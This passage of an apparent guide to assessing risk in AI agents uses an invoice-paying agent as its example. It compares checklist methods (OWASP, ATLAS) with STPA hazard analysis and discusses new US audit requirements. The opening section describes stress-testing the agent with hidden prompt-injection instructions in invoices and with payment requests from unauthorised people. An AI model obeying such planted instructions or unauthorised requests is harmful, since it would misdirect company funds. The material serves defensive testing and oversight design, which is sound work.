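They measure the cost of a hazard as the share of successes that it removes:

cost = 1 − (success rate with the hazard / success rate without it)

If the payment agent handled 90% of invoices correctly in the control and 54% with the hazard (invented figures), the hazard would reduce its success rate by 1 − 54/90 = 40%.

For the stronger models, requests from people without authority were the most damaging of the four, causing a 55% loss. This matters for the invoice agent because a supplier's employee could ask in good faith for payment to a different account. A tester who worked only from the prompt injection entry might hide instructions in many invoices but never try a polite email from a real person.

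Running the combined version is also worthwhile. If the agent handles a timeout and a pending change of bank details separately but fails when both happen at once, fixing how it handles either one alone may not be enough.

Lia and Dipta also require the agent to have the information it needs to refuse. The test for U2 would fail this requirement, because the payment agent can't see the officer's check. A wrong payment in that test would show a missing connection in the control structure, not a poor decision by the agent. The company should add the connection and then test whether the agent respects the check, or have the payment tool block the supplier until the officer has finished.

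### When to repeat the analysis

If someone has recorded which scenario, command and loss each test belongs to, the analyst can redo only the work that a change affects. If the furniture maker gives the payment agent a tool for issuing refunds, the analyst returns to the control structure and asks the four questions about refunds. The analyst must also check how refunds affect the existing commands, since a refund could make a paid invoice look unpaid. A change in permissions requires the same steps. A new edition of OWASP's list mainly affects the search for attacks, and a new model means running the tests again.

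The company may conclude that it shouldn't let an agent send payments at all. Doshi and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings it may be right to give agents very little autonomy, or to leave them out of the system. Here the agents could prepare a batch of payments for the officer to send. That would take the officer some time each day, but the final command would come from someone who can phone the supplier.

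### When a list alone may be enough

Few companies would do all this for an assistant that answers staff questions about a public product manual. A checklist is quicker, and the extra analysis would sometimes find little that matters.

| A list alone may be enough if | It is not enough if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can only read | It can write, send, spend or delete | A mistaken command can't change anything if the agent has no such commands |
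| People can easily reverse its effects | Some effects are permanent | People can correct an unforeseen mistake after it happens |
| The design is familiar | The design or its combination of tools is new | List-makers have had time to collect the failures of familiar designs |
| One person or program controls each action | Several people or agents share control | Gaps between controllers belong to no single component, so a check of components can miss them |

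All four conditions in the first column should hold, because each covers a different danger. An agent that can only read may still leak what it reads, so the condition should also require that the data be harmless or that the agent have no way to send it out. Staff can reverse an action only if they notice the mistake in time and have already tried the procedure. A refund doesn't undo all the harm if, for example, a supplier who was charged twice missed its own payroll before the money came back.

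The furniture maker's system fails all four conditions. If the company removed the payment tool and the ability to edit bank details, leaving one agent that only flags invoices that don't match an order, the system would come close to meeting them. A wrong flag would waste a few minutes of the officer's time. The company would still need to make sure staff didn't start paying every unflagged invoice without checking it, because the agent would then be controlling payments.

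### What audits require

Companies also use lists because they expect an auditor to ask for them. The newest American audit requirements leave the choice of method fairly open.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an outside auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal compliance controls. California and New York have similar laws but don't require these audits, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes.

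The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. Neither provision names OWASP, ATLAS or any kind of hazard analysis. The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" could still cover the OWASP and ATLAS lists if enough companies treat them as the normal way to assess a system.

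The same text requires the audit report to describe the auditor's method and assess whether the developer has named and empowered senior staff to run its controls. The second requirement is closer to STPA's analysis of who can give a command than to anything in a list of attacks. But the law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and applies only to companies that train the largest models, so it wouldn't require anyone to audit a furniture maker's payment agent.

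The federal arrangement is a voluntary White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the others. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having what the White House calls "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

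None of these three accounts mentions OWASP, ATLAS or a hazard analysis. One aim of the controls is to keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. This aim resembles an STPA constraint, since it names a result to prevent without assuming an attacker. The companies will have to decide how to look for ways that result could happen, and they could satisfy the published wording with a list, STPA or something much weaker than either.

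### Should auditors use lists as the standard?

There are good practical reasons to use a checklist such as OWASP's. Two auditors who follow its headings can compare two companies, whereas with STPA each company would define its own losses and draw its own diagram. A checklist is also free and takes less time to apply, and an outsider can easily see if a company has left out a topic such as its supply chain. An auditor who wants more detail than the ten headings provide can use OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide from November 2026 that covers access controls, testing and systems with several agents.

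Companies put their effort into whatever the auditor scores. Suppose the furniture maker's auditor gives marks for defences against prompt injection but none for preventing duplicate payments. The company would then score higher by adding a second injection filter than by adding an idempotency key, even if it had never received a malicious invoice and paid somebody twice every month. This is a prediction from incentives, not a measured effect of AI audits, but the concern is strong enough that a checklist should set the minimum an audit covers, not the maximum.

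Requiring STPA documents as well wouldn't remove the problem, because a company can fill in tables of unsafe control actions just as mechanically as ten headings. It would be better for the auditor to pick a few commands from the agent's actual permissions and ask for the scenarios and tests that cover each one. The commands should come from the permissions because the analysts' diagram won't show any they forgot. The auditor should then repeat at least one test. For the payment agent, they could cut the connection to a test bank just after a payment request, let the agent carry on, and count the payments in the bank's ledger.
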